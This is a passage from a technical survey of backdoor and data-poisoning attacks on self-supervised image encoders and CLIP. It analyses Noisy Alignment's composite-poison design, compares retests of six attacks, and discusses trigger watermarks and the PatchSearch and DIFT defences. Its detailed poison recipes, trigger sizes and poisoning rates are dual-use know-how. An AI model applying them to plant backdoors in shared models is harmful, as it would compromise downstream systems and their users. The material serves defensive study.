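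Jia and colleagues tested each term by removing it, using an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier for STL-10, with "truck" as the target. The full loss gave a success rate of 99.7%. Without $L_0$ the rate was 9.5%, about chance level, and without $L_1$ it was 59.2%. Removing $L_2$ lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 76% to 50%. It also lowered the success rate to 9.1%, because the classifier no longer recognised the reference truck.

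These experiments used a single reference photograph from the internet, and the choice of photograph greatly affected the results. Of three truck photographs, one gave a success rate of 99.7%, another 11.6% and the third 0.2%. The classifier had misclassified the last two, so it gave triggered images the same wrong labels. Using all three together gave 99.2%, so an attacker who is unsure which photograph will work can use several.

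The shadow images don't have to come from the original pre-training data. With 10,000 photographs of food, the success rate was still 98.2% on STL-10, 93.3% on traffic signs and 84.8% on house numbers. The team also modified two published encoders, one that Google pre-trained on ImageNet and CLIP's image encoder. Success rates were at least 98.9% on all three downstream datasets.

Later training-control attacks are designed to be harder to detect. Tao, Wang and colleagues introduced DRUPE in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*. BadEncoder leaves the features of triggered images in a tight, separate group, while DRUPE spreads them out and moves them among the features of clean images. INACTIVE, the attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, learns a faint trigger that differs from the colour changes used in augmentation, and reached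 an average success rate of 99.1%.

### Alignment and compression

Chen and colleagues asked what BadEncoder's loss does that poisoned images had so far failed to do. They reduce the attack to the ordinary pre-training loss plus one term,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\cos(v,u)\right]$$

where $v$ is the feature vector of a triggered shadow image and $u$ is that of a reference image, scaled to length 1. They then split $v$ into a part along $u$ and a part perpendicular to it:

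$$v=\alpha u+v_\perp,\qquad \alpha=v^\top u$$

The number $\alpha$ measures how strongly the triggered image resembles the reference image. The vector $v_\perp$ contains everything else, such as the features of the panda that the shadow image actually shows. In these terms,

$$\cos(v,u)=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\|v_\perp\|^2}}$$

and the derivatives of the loss for a single pair are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\alpha}=-\frac{\|v_\perp\|^2}{(\alpha^2+\|v_\perp\|^2)^{3/2}},\qquad\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\|v_\perp\|^2}=\frac{\alpha}{2(\alpha^2+\|v_\perp\|^2)^{3/2}}$$

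The derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is negative, so increasing $\alpha$ lowers the loss. The derivative with respect to $v_\perp$ is positive whenever $\alpha$ is positive, so shrinking $v_\perp$ lowers the loss too. Chen and colleagues call the first effect alignment and the second compression.

They argue that earlier data-only attacks achieve alignment but not compression. In their illustration, a classifier gives a triggered panda picture a 32% probability of being a dog, the target class, and a 54% probability of being a panda. The trigger has moved the picture towards dogs, but the classifier still labels it a panda. Suppressing the panda's features would let the attack succeed even if the trigger moved the picture no closer to dogs.

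Algebraically, the two effects are less distinct than their names suggest, because cosine similarity depends only on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\|v_\perp\|$. If $\alpha=0.6$ and $\|v_\perp\|=0.8$, the similarity is 0.6. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.8 increases it to 0.71, and so does lowering $\|v_\perp\|$ to 0.6. If the features have a fixed length of 1, as they effectively do in two-view training, then $\alpha^2+\|v_\perp\|^2=1$, so changing one part also changes the other.

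The more useful distinction is which images carry the trigger. In SSL-Backdoor, every image with the trigger also shows the target class, so nothing in pre-training teaches the encoder to disregard a panda next to the trigger. BadEncoder puts the trigger on thousands of unrelated pictures and trains the encoder to pull their representations towards those of the same reference images. The encoder can do this only by responding to the trigger and discounting the rest of the picture.

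### Pairing the views directly

As an intermediate step, Chen and colleagues kept the standard two-view loss but chose some of the pairs. In these pairs, one view came from a triggered shadow image and the other from a reference image, and training treated them as two views of the same image. On ImageNet-100, this attack had success rates between 96.1% and 98.5%, slightly higher than BadEncoder's. The features of triggered images also collapsed in directions perpendicular to the reference features, as expected from the compression argument.

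An ordinary two-view loss can therefore create a strong backdoor if it is applied to the right pairs. An attacker who controls only the data cannot choose the pairs, but can put a reference image and a shadow image containing the trigger in one picture and let random cropping separate them, as in PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder.

### The composite image

A useful pair has one crop that contains the whole trigger and stays within the shadow image, and one crop that lies within the reference image. Let $p_1(s)$ and $p_2(s)$ be the probabilities that a square crop with side $s$ meets the first and second conditions, respectively. Chen and colleagues look for the layout that maximises $p_1(s)\,p_2(s)$ averaged over crop sizes. They also require that the crops not overlap, which follows from the first two conditions if the shadow and reference images don't overlap.

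For two square pictures of equal size, the best layout puts them side by side without a gap or border, with the trigger in the centre of the shadow image. The composite is twice as wide as it is high. Stacking the pictures vertically works the same way, and the attack chooses at random among the four arrangements.

Suppose that each picture has sides of length 1, the crops have sides of 0.5 and the trigger has sides of 0.2. A crop's left edge can then vary over a distance of 1.5 and its top edge over 0.5. For the crop to contain the trigger and stay inside the shadow image, each edge must fall within a range of 0.3, so

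$$p_1=\frac{0.3}{1.5}\times\frac{0.3}{0.5}=0.12$$

A crop's horizontal position can vary over 1.5 units, and the crop lies inside the reference image for 0.5 of them, at any vertical position, so $p_2=1/3$. The probability that the first crop shows the trigger and the second shows the reference image is $0.12\times1/3=0.04$. The opposite order is equally likely, which gives 0.08 in total. A gap of 0.5 between the pictures would lower the total to 0.045, because more crops would land in or across the gap.

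Crops this small are only illustrative, since the experiments used crops that covered at least 20% of the image. If the composite keeps its shape, the smallest square crop has a side of about 0.63. A crop of that size contains the trigger whenever it lies inside the shadow image, and the total probability is about 14%. This probability falls as the crops grow, and reaches zero when they are as wide as the reference image. When Chen and colleagues required crops to cover at least 80% of the image, the attack's success rate fell to 0.5%, which confirmed that the attack depends on such separation.

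Noisy Alignment's construction is less new than its theory. The trigger version of PoisonedEncoder used the same kind of composite, and CorruptEncoder already used almost the same layout. Noisy Alignment mainly adds a reason to surround the trigger with a full photograph of something else, and tests the idea on larger images and with many more reference images.

### Results for four training methods

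For ImageNet-100, Chen and colleagues added about 650 composites, which gave a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and pre-trained a ResNet-18 for 300 epochs. The triggers were the coloured squares from SSL-Backdoor, at a size of 50 by 50 pixels. The table compares Noisy Alignment with SSL-Backdoor and with the two attacks that require control of training.

| Dataset | Method | SSL-Backdoor | Noisy Alignment | Paired views | BadEncoder |
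|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | MoCo v2 | 50.9% | 84.8% | 97.3% | 97.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 70.2% | 71.4% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimSiam | 51.2% | 97.1% | 96.1% | 94.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 33.9% | 64.8% | 97.7% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v2 | 67.6% | 75.9% | 69.3% | 72.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 40.1% | 72.6% | 74.1% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimSiam | 69.1% | 79.9% | 78.9% | 65.1% |
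| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 69.2% | 85.6% | 79.5% | 77.9% |

Noisy Alignment beat SSL-Backdoor in every row, though its lead on ImageNet-100 ranged from 1 point with BYOL to 46 with SimSiam. Clean accuracy was about the same for both attacks. With SimSiam, the poisoned images did as well as direct control of training, but with SimCLR and BYOL they fell about 30 points short of the paired-view attack. Since the paired views worked almost equally well with all four methods, the shortfall probably comes from how random cropping produces the pairs, not from the methods' loss functions.

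The poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 was probably 5%, ten times the 0.5% that the paper states for both datasets. The paper reports about 2,500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, which is 5% of the 50,000 training images. It is also half of one class, the same proportion as the 650 poisoned images on ImageNet-100.

On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment also outperformed BadEncoder with three of the four methods, although Chen and colleagues describe control of training as an upper bound. That bound holds in principle, because an attacker who controls training could train on the same composites. BadEncoder evidently performed below its best in these runs. Jia and colleagues had reported 98.5% for it on CIFAR-10, using a larger trigger and an encoder pre-trained on STL-10.

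The claim that Noisy Alignment is the strongest data-only attack holds only if one discounts BLTO, whose trigger also fools many clean encoders. BLTO had higher raw success rates than Noisy Alignment on ImageNet-100 with BYOL and on CIFAR-10 with all four methods.

### What the attack depends on

Chen and colleagues varied the settings with MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100. The success rate was 55% when 0.2% of the images (about 260) were poisoned, and 95% when 1% were. Larger triggers also raised the success rate. A 10-by-10-pixel square almost never worked, a 30-by-30 square reached 53%, and a 100-by-100 square reached 99%, though that square covers about a fifth of the picture. Larger networks were at least as vulnerable, with success rates of 86.9% for a ResNet-50 and 90.5% for a Swin transformer. A faint pattern blended into the whole image worked slightly better than the square.

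When all the composites used the same arrangement, the success rate was between 98.0% and 98.5%, compared with 84.8% for random arrangements. This doesn't fit the layout theory, in which the four arrangements are equivalent because turning a composite doesn't change how often the crops separate. By contrast, mixing arrangements helped in the PoisonedEncoder experiments. Chen and colleagues kept the random version because they expect it to generalise better, so their main results may understate what the attack can do under fixed conditions.

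The number of reference images also matters, and it complicates the comparison with CorruptEncoder+, which had a success rate of 55.1% with MoCo v2. Noisy Alignment used as many reference images as poisoned images, about 650. The team ran CorruptEncoder+, which was designed to work with very few reference images, using the ones its inventors supplied. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment kept improving up to about 1,000 reference images but needed only about 200 different shadow images. Some of its advantage may therefore come from showing the encoder more varied examples of the target class, not from compression. Running both attacks with the same reference images, and replacing the shadow image with a plain background, would separate the two explanations.

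### Several targets and unfamiliar classes

An attacker can plant several backdoors in one encoder by giving each target class its own trigger. Chen and colleagues tested this with SimSiam, adding half as many composites for each target as there are images in a class. Success rates were 97.4% and 98.3% for two pairs of classes, 96.7% and 96.5% for two groups of three, and 94.3% and 92.7% for two groups of four. The total poisoning rate rose with the number of targets, to about 2% for four, so the test doesn't show how many backdoors fit into a fixed number of poisoned images.

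Another test used reference images from outside the pre-training dataset. When they came from a different set of ImageNet classes, the success rate was 77.1% with MoCo v2 and 84.3% with SimSiam. It fell to 59.0% and 52.1% with images from STL-10, and to 42.9% and 49.8% with images from CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues list Noisy Alignment among the attacks that assume the pre-training data already contain the target class. The result with other ImageNet classes suggests that clean images of the target class help but aren't essential, since the attacker's own composites can introduce the class.

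### Adding captions

Chen and colleagues also adapted the attack to CLIP. They replaced the reference image with a caption that names the target class, such as "a photo of a dog", so the attacker no longer needs composites. This version is very close to the patch attack of Carlini and Terzis.

The team trained CLIP from scratch on 50,000 captioned images and poisoned 250 of them (0.5%, although the paper states 0.05%). The attack succeeded every time when the trigger was on unrelated pictures, and 87.1% of the time when it was on pictures of the target class. The captions were of the same kind in both cases and only the content of the pictures changed, so this comparison is some of the better evidence for the compression argument. It also agrees with the earlier finding that truthful captions make an attack on CLIP less efficient.

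The attack also worked on models that were already trained. After fine-tuning on poisoned pairs, the success rate was 100% for a CLIP model and 99.0% for SigLIP, a similar image-text model with a different loss. A CLIP model trained from scratch for 50 epochs reached 93.1%, although it classified only 16.2% of ordinary images correctly. When the team put image-only poisons into CLIP's training data, SSL-Backdoor's images succeeded more often than the composites, at 99.9% against 91.3%. The composites are designed to create pairs through cropping, which CLIP doesn't need because its training data already comes in pairs.

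### Why a trigger in one view can be enough

Noisy Alignment appears to contradict the control experiment by Saha and colleagues, in which the attack almost stopped working when the trigger could appear in only one view. In the pairs that Noisy Alignment tries to create, the trigger is also in only one view. The conflict is clearer in the paired-view attack, where the trigger was never in both views but the success rate with MoCo v2 was 97.3%.

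The conflict probably arises because both views in the control experiment showed the same object, such as a Rottweiler, so the encoder could match them without the square. Neither paper explains the conflict this way. In a separated composite, one view shows a Rottweiler and the other shows the square with a different object, such as a panda, bus, teapot or lobster. Across hundreds of composites, only the square consistently appears with the Rottweilers.

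An invented calculation shows how different the incentives are. Suppose that the encoder already gives two crops of the same dog features with a similarity of 0.9. If it now adds to the first view a trigger response of equal strength, pointing in the direction of the second view's features, the similarity rises to

$$\frac{0.9+1}{\sqrt{2+2\times0.9}}\approx0.97$$

The gain in similarity is 0.07. For a panda and a dog with perpendicular features, the same response raises the similarity from 0 to $1/\sqrt{2}\approx0.71$, and suppressing the panda as well would raise it to 1. The training objective therefore rewards linking the trigger to the dog in the composite ten times as much, and it also rewards discounting the panda.

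Chen and colleagues nearly give this explanation when they justify keeping the two crops apart. They warn that the encoder can use any other information the views share as a shortcut, matching them without learning the link between trigger and target. But they don't apply this point to the control experiment, and the experiments also differ in other ways. The paired-view attack may have supplied far more poisoned pairs than the 0.5% of images in the control. Real composites also produce many crops containing parts of both pictures, so the trigger is often in both views.

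A direct test would use shadow images that show the target class. One view would still contain the trigger and the other the reference image, but both would contain a Rottweiler. If shared content made the control experiment fail, the attack should weaken sharply.

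## Six attacks retested under one protocol

The attack papers use different datasets, training settings and numbers of poisoned images, so their success rates can't be ranked. In May 2026, Dai and colleagues published a retest, in a single framework, of six attacks invented by others: SSL-Backdoor, PoisonedEncoder, CTRL, BLTO, CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment. They poisoned 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, with "truck" as the target class, and pre-trained a ResNet-18 for 600 epochs with each of four training methods.

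### Results on two datasets

The table gives the attack success rates reported on CIFAR-10. For SSL-Backdoor and BLTO, only the lowest and highest of the four rates were reported, so the other cells show the range.

| Attack | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 13–39% | about 13% | about 39% | 13–39% |
| PoisonedEncoder | about 10% | about 10% | about 10% | about 10% |
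| CTRL | 97.9% | about 10% | about 66% | 93.2% |
| BLTO | 90.8% | 90.8–92.8% | 92.8% | 90.8–92.8% |
| CorruptEncoder | about 10% | about 10% | about 10% | about 10% |
| Noisy Alignment | nearly 100% | above 88% | nearly 100% | above 88% |

Chance level is 10%, so PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder failed with every method, and CTRL failed with MoCo v2. Accuracy on ordinary images was between 75% and 85% throughout.

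The paper is inconsistent about Noisy Alignment's success rate. The results section reports above 88% with all four methods, but a later passage reports over 99% on CIFAR-10. The higher figure may refer only to the two best methods, or to a peak during training.

Dai and colleagues then dropped the two failed attacks and ran the other four on ImageNet-100. Chen and colleagues had already compared Noisy Alignment with competing attacks on that dataset in 2025, and the two sets of results only partly agree.

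| Attack on ImageNet-100 | 2025 comparison | 2026 retest |
|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 34–70% | near chance |
| CTRL | 0–5% | near chance |
| BLTO | 32–78% | about 80% |
| Noisy Alignment | 65–97% | about 85% with MoCo v2, close to 100% with the others |

SSL-Backdoor shows by far the largest gap. The results for CorruptEncoder also conflict. Its improved version, CorruptEncoder+, succeeded 20% to 55% of the time in the 2025 comparison, but the original version never did better than chance in the retest.

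### Image size and trigger size

Dai and colleagues blame SSL-Backdoor's failure on the size of its patch. They kept the patch at the same pixel size on both datasets, so a square patch that covers a good part of a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image is tiny on a 224-by-224 ImageNet-100 image. They don't state the size, but their image-similarity scores, where 1 means identical, give an idea of it. Adding the patch lowered the score by 0.12 on CIFAR-10 and by only 0.009 on ImageNet-100. A patch covering 5% of the image, as in the original attack, should lower it by roughly 0.05.

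Chen and colleagues instead scaled the patch with the image, using 50 by 50 pixels on ImageNet-100 (5.0% of the image) and 8 by 8 on CIFAR-10 (6.3%). SSL-Backdoor then did about equally well on both datasets, with success rates of 34% to 70% on ImageNet-100 and 40% to 69% on CIFAR-10. Higher resolution therefore doesn't defeat the attack if the patch grows too.

Patch size is the best-supported explanation for the SSL-Backdoor gap, but neither team tested it directly. Noisy Alignment also uses a patch. In the 2025 experiments, it almost never worked on ImageNet-100 with a 10-by-10 square, but in the retest it worked nearly every time. Either Dai and colleagues used a larger patch for Noisy Alignment than for SSL-Backdoor, or something other than patch size made the difference.

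They similarly argue that CTRL fails because its fixed pattern spreads too thinly over a large image. The trigger's formula suggests how this could happen. Li and colleagues, who introduced CTRL, divided the image into blocks 32 pixels wide, where a magnitude of 50 shifts each colour value by up to 3. If the retest treated the whole 224-pixel image as one block, the shift would be at most $2\times50/224\approx0.45$ per frequency, and rounding to whole colour values could erase much of it. A measure of visible difference fits this guess, at 0.093 for CTRL on CIFAR-10 and 0.00006 on ImageNet-100. If the guess is right, the retest shows that an unscaled trigger fails, but not that CTRL can't work on large images.

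### Blur and other augmentations

The papers also disagree about CTRL on CIFAR-10. The table sets the retest beside the 2025 comparison and the original study.

| CTRL on CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 comparison, with blur | 22.0% | 11.2% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| 2025 comparison, without blur | 81.1% | 40.1% | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| Original study, without blur | 85.3% | not tested | 61.9% | 74.9% |
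| 2026 retest | 97.9% | about 10% | about 66% | 93.2% |

The top two rows come from the same team and differ only in blur, so they are good evidence that blur matters. Dai and colleagues don't list their augmentations, but their results for SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam look like the rows without blur, so they probably left it out on CIFAR-10.

Blur can't explain the whole difference, because with SimCLR the retest result was 17 points above the 2025 figure without blur, even though the retest used fewer poisoned images. Trigger strength at test time could explain this gap, since it made a large difference in Li and colleagues' experiments. Neither comparison gives the strength it used.

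The MoCo v2 results are harder to explain. CTRL reached 40.1% against MoCo v2 without blur in one paper and stayed at chance in the other. Dai and colleagues suggest that MoCo v2's slowly updated second encoder may make it less sensitive to a fixed frequency pattern. But BYOL has one too, and CTRL succeeded against BYOL 66% of the time. Perhaps the four training recipes used different augmentations.

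### How much poison, and how many clean trucks

Different poisoning rates can't explain why SSL-Backdoor failed on ImageNet-100. Chen and colleagues poisoned about 650 images there, half of the target class. If the retest kept its rate of 1%, it poisoned about twice as many, which should have made the attack stronger. The extra images may partly explain why BLTO did better in the retest.

On CIFAR-10 the difference is reversed: the 2025 paper used about 2,500 poisoned images and the 2026 paper used 500. This could be why SSL-Backdoor reached 68% with MoCo v2 in the earlier paper and 13% in the later one. However, its rate with BYOL was almost the same in both, at 40% and 39%. Noisy Alignment did better with fewer poisoned images, reaching more than 88%, compared with 73% to 86% in the earlier paper.

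Dai and colleagues attribute the failures of PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder to competition from clean truck images. Their own results for Noisy Alignment count against this as a general rule. Noisy Alignment also joins a picture of a truck to a picture with a trigger, and it succeeded against all four methods in a dataset with the same 5,000 truck images. The 2025 figures for CorruptEncoder+ also seem to come from a target class that was present in the data.

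Clean truck images could still matter when an attacker has few reference images. The original CorruptEncoder experiments used three, while the original Noisy Alignment uses as many reference images as poisoned images. Repeating three trucks across hundreds of composites may not teach the encoder to link the trigger to trucks in general. Dai and colleagues don't report how many reference images they gave each attack.

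### Different versions under one name

The two CorruptEncoder results conflict less than they appear to, because they come from different versions of the attack and different datasets. Chen and colleagues ran only CorruptEncoder+, which uses extra support images, on ImageNet-100. Dai and colleagues ran only the basic version, on CIFAR-10. The original CorruptEncoder experiments also used images larger than CIFAR-10's, so nobody has shown that the attack works on 32-pixel images, where the pasted object and the trigger are each only a few pixels wide. Running both versions on both datasets would show whether the version or the dataset explains the difference.

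PoisonedEncoder may have failed for a simpler reason. Dai and colleagues describe its main version, which has no trigger, and don't mention the separate variant that has one. If they ran the main version, adding a trigger to an image wouldn't move it into the target class, so one would expect a 10% success rate.

The same thing appears to have happened in an earlier retest. Li and colleagues measured success rates of 10.7% to 11.1% for PoisonedEncoder on CIFAR-10, and about 1% on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. They explained that the attack targets specific inputs and so doesn't generalise to every image with a trigger. But the attack's inventors also tested a variant with a trigger, which worked well on an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10. Two retests therefore count PoisonedEncoder as a failed backdoor, though they may not have tested the variant with a trigger.

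### When and how success is measured

Chen and colleagues measured each attack at the end of training rather than at its peak. This lowers the figures for an attack such as CorruptEncoder, which peaked early in their runs and then often declined. The timing doesn't explain the failures in the retest, though, because Dai and colleagues tracked success rates over all 600 epochs. PoisonedEncoder never rose above chance, and CorruptEncoder stayed near 10%. Timing could explain smaller differences, such as those for BLTO, whose success rate on ImageNet-100 fluctuated considerably.

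The encoders in the retest were also weaker, with 32% to 53% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 images, compared with 66% to 80% in 2025. A weak encoder might not learn to connect a small patch with a class. But Noisy Alignment succeeded on encoders that were just as weak, so low accuracy doesn't always prevent backdoors.

The choice of target class may also have affected the results. The ImageNet-100 examples in the retest show "nautilus", a class on which SSL-Backdoor also did poorly in the BLTO study. Success rates in the original SSL-Backdoor study varied widely between targets, so results from a single target may not be typical.

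### Planting a trigger to prove that data were used

Dai and colleagues retested the attacks partly to find ones that dataset owners could use to protect their data. Before releasing a dataset, the owner adds a few images containing a trigger that only the owner knows. If a company later trains an encoder on the dataset without permission, the encoder should react to the trigger. The usual alternative, fingerprinting, looks for traces that any training set leaves in a model. It has no secret key, so someone else could apply the same method and falsely claim the data.

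Such a watermark doesn't need to change any predicted label. It only has to make triggered images more alike in the model's output than ordinary images are. The owner sends the suspect model $n$ clean pictures from classes other than the target, then the same pictures with the trigger, and computes

$$S=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(x_i,x_j),\qquad \Delta=S'-S$$

where $x_i$ is the model's output for clean picture $i$, so that $S$ is the average similarity between two clean pictures. $S'$ is the same average for the triggered copies. If $\Delta$ is above a threshold and a statistical test gives a p-value below 0.05, the owner concludes that the model trained on the marked data. The idea resembles the backdoor z-score that Carlini and Terzis used for CLIP.

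SSL-Backdoor with MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10 illustrates the advantage. The attack barely worked, with a success rate of 13%, but $\Delta$ for the encoder's features was 0.054, compared with 0.022 to 0.024 for encoders trained on three other datasets.

The evidence that an owner could rely on this in a dispute is weaker. For each setting, Dai and colleagues tested four encoders trained on the marked dataset, one per method, and twelve trained on other data. They chose the thresholds using the same sixteen encoders, which makes the test look more accurate than it would be on new ones. Even on these encoders, the thresholds don't always work. For BLTO on ImageNet-100, they recommend a threshold between 0.10 and 0.12. At 0.10, the test would wrongly flag three of the twelve encoders trained on other data, which had values of 0.102, 0.107 and 0.119. At 0.12, it would flag none of the twelve but would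 miss the MoCo v2 encoder trained on the marked data, which had a value of 0.110.

The comparison also lacks encoders trained on a clean copy of the same dataset. This baseline matters most for BLTO, because its trigger can affect encoders that were never trained on poisoned images.

When a company reveals only the predicted label, Dai and colleagues set the similarity of two labels to 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Their results in this setting are hard to reconcile with the success rates. If 90% of triggered images received the label "truck", at least $0.9^2=81\%$ of pairs would match, compared with about 11% for clean images spread evenly over nine classes. $\Delta$ should then be about 0.7, but for BLTO on CIFAR-10 it was 0.11 to 0.17. The gap is wider for Noisy Alignment on ImageNet-100, where $\Delta$ never exceeded 0.01 even though the attack supposedly succeeded almost every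 time with three of the methods.

Training the downstream classifier may have weakened the backdoors, or the calculation may contain errors. At least one entry must be wrong, because it lists $\Delta$ as −3.54 and a difference between two cosine similarities can't be lower than −2.

The watermarks also differ in how well they survive reuse of the encoder. The team fine-tuned SimCLR encoders pretrained on marked CIFAR-10 on two other datasets and compared the predicted probabilities. BLTO's $\Delta$ rose from 0.17 to 0.30 and 0.33, while CTRL's fell from 0.31 to 0.10 and 0.12. Noisy Alignment gave the strongest signal overall, but its composite images are easy to spot, so a company could filter them out. An owner who uses a strong attack as a watermark also plants a real backdoor, which anyone who learns the trigger could exploit.

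### Larger data, larger networks and other tasks

Both datasets in the retest are thousands of times smaller than LAION-400M. Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned images fixed while enlarging a dataset of captioned images, but neither comparison in the retest did this. The results therefore don't show how many poisoned images an attack on web-scale data would need.

The networks are also small. Dai and colleagues used only a ResNet-18. Chen and colleagues tried larger networks, but only with their own attack. They used base-sized transformers only for models that learn from captions. Neither team tested DINOv2 or DINOv3, which are closer to what companies use.

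Both comparisons also cover only classification. People also use these encoders to find objects, outline them or search for similar pictures. A trigger that changes the features of a whole image may not change those of each small region, so a high success rate in classification doesn't imply that an attack would make a system outline the wrong object.

Clustering is one of the few other tasks with published results. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) attacks networks that sort images into groups without labels. These networks train with a two-view loss like SimCLR's and a second loss for the groups. For each group, the network computes the probability that each image in a batch belongs to it, once from each set of views, and the second loss makes the two lists of probabilities similar. If a patch makes the encoder produce similar representations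 for poisoned images, this loss can cause the network to put them in the same group.

The attacker pastes coloured squares onto 5% to 20% of the training images but has no influence on the network or its training. The threat model also rules out access to labels, but the main experiments give each true class its own trigger, which requires knowing the class of every poisoned image. This assumption is stronger than the stated one but still realistic, because an attacker could sort the images by eye.

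At test time, Zhou and colleagues put one class's trigger on images of another class. The table shows the share of images in the correct group when 10% of the training images were poisoned.

| Dataset | Clean network, with trigger | Poisoned network, no trigger | Poisoned network, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 89.0% | 88.4% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet-Dogs | 36.5% | 25.1% | 10.1% |
| STL-10 | 74.5% | 76.5% | 10.4% |

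The triggers hardly affected clean networks, so the damage comes from the poisoning. On ImageNet-Dogs the attack was not well hidden, because accuracy on images without a trigger also fell, from 36.6% to 25.1%. When the team poisoned only one class of ImageNet-10, accuracy on triggered images was 80.5%, so a large part of the effect depends on having many triggers.

Of the four network designs tested on ImageNet-10, the one built on a vision transformer lost the most accuracy. Its accuracy fell from 89.4% to 28.8%.

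These datasets have only 13,000 to 19,500 images, and even the lowest poisoning rate is five times the one in the retest. Zhou and colleagues also measure only how much the grouping deteriorates. They don't report how often a triggered image lands in its trigger's group, the equivalent of an attack success rate. Their experiments show that a data-only attacker can disrupt clustering, but not how reliably the attacker can choose an image's group.

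## Defences: filtering the data, changing the training, repairing the encoder

Someone who pre-trains an encoder on collected images can remove suspicious images first, change the training method, or repair the encoder afterwards. Someone who downloads a trained encoder can only repair it or check the images that pass through it. Dataset hashes don't catch images that an attacker poisoned before the curator collected them. The filters for CLIP compare images with their captions, so they can't be used on image-only collections.

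### PatchSearch: finding patches that move other images

PatchSearch, the filter introduced in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, needs no labels, captions or trusted images. It relies on the fact that a trigger covers little of a picture but strongly affects its features. The defender pre-trains an encoder on the suspect data, backdoor included, and then follows these steps:

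1. Compute the features of all training images and sort them into 1,000 clusters, with each image in the cluster whose centre is nearest.
2. For a given image, find the region that most influences its cluster assignment and cut out a square of 60 by 60 pixels there. Grad-CAM, an existing method, finds such regions for classifiers. Here the cluster centres take the place of classes.
3. Paste the square onto 1,000 other images and count how many move into the first image's cluster. This count is the image's poison score. The 1,000 images come from near the centres of their own clusters, so they are hard to move.
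4. Score two random images from each cluster and give the cluster the higher of the two scores. Drop the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeat with the rest until none remain.
5. Paste the 20 highest-scoring squares onto training images and train a small classifier to recognise images that contain them. Remove every training image that it flags.
6. Pre-train a new encoder on what is left.

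In symbols, if $c(x)$ is the cluster of image $x$, $t_i$ is the square cut from image $x_i$, and $X_f$ is the set of 1,000 test images, then

$$\text{score}(x_i)=\#\{x\in X_f:\ c(x)\ne c(x_i)\ \text{ and }\ c(x\oplus t_i)=c(x_i)\}$$

Dropping clusters saves most of the work. The rounds in step 4 score $2{,}000+1{,}500+1{,}125+\dots\approx 2{,}000/(1-0.75)=8{,}000$ images, about 6% of ImageNet-100.

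Tejankar and colleagues tested the filter on SSL-Backdoor's coloured-square triggers. With BYOL and 0.5% poisoning, the final classifier found 98% of the poisoned images. About 41% of the 1,115 images it removed were clean, a small loss from a dataset of 127,000. The attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 0.7%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 66%. With MoCo-v3 and 1% poisoning, the success rate fell from 51.2% to 1.5%. On dishes from Food101, the filter cut false positives from 3,127 to 32.

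The main drawback of filtering is that it requires a second pre-training run. Defenders also can't know in advance whether a dataset is poisoned, so they may filter a clean one. Doing so removed about 6,000 images and lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 69.2%.

PatchSearch works only if the first encoder learns the backdoor well. The attack on MoCo v2 was too weak for the search to detect, succeeding 14.2% of the time. The team therefore searched with a MoCo-v3 encoder and trained MoCo v2 on the filtered images, which reduced the success rate to 0.8%. A defender should search with a method that is easy to attack, even when training the final model with another.

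The defender also has to guess the size of the trigger. Detection worked best when the cut-out square was close to the trigger's true size of 50 pixels, and it could fail badly at other sizes. At a wrong size, most images get similar scores, so the team suggests trying several sizes and keeping the one whose scores vary most relative to their mean. This rule picked the best size in all four cases they tried.

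The method may work less well at lower poisoning rates, since it was tested only at 0.5% and 1%. An average cluster in these experiments has 127 images, so 650 poisoned images could fill about five clusters. If poisoned images made up only a tenth of a cluster, two random draws would include at least one poisoned image $1-0.9^2=19\%$ of the time, and the cluster would usually look harmless. The method also works only on patches smaller than the objects in the picture. CTRL's pattern spreads across the whole image, so it leaves no square patch to cut out.

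### DIFT: finding dense groups during training

*DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) avoids the second pre-training run by looking for poisoned images during the first. It assumes that images with the same trigger have unusually similar features and therefore form a dense group, but it doesn't assume that the trigger is a patch.

After each epoch, the program measures the distance $d_k(z_i)$ from the features $z_i$ of each image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The density is $1/d_k(z_i)$, and the images with the highest densities become candidates. Some ordinary images also lie in dense regions, so the defender needs ten clean images of each class, called anchors, for comparison. If $a_{c,j}$ is the feature vector of anchor $j$ in class $c$, the program computes

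$$\text{MinDist}(z)=\min_{c}\ \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\|z-a_{c,j}\|$$

A poisoned image should be far from the anchors of every class, whereas an ordinary image of a truck should be close to the truck anchors. The program splits the candidates into a near group and a far group, keeps the far group as a list of suspects, and removes any image that doesn't fall in the far group again after later epochs. Once the list is stable, the program adds images with similar features, because the earlier steps favour precision and miss some of the poisoned images.

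Removing the detected images isn't enough, since the encoder has already learned the trigger. DIFT therefore trains briefly on the $n$ detected images to push their features apart:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\sqrt{\|z_i-z_j\|^2+\epsilon}+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|z_i\|^2$$

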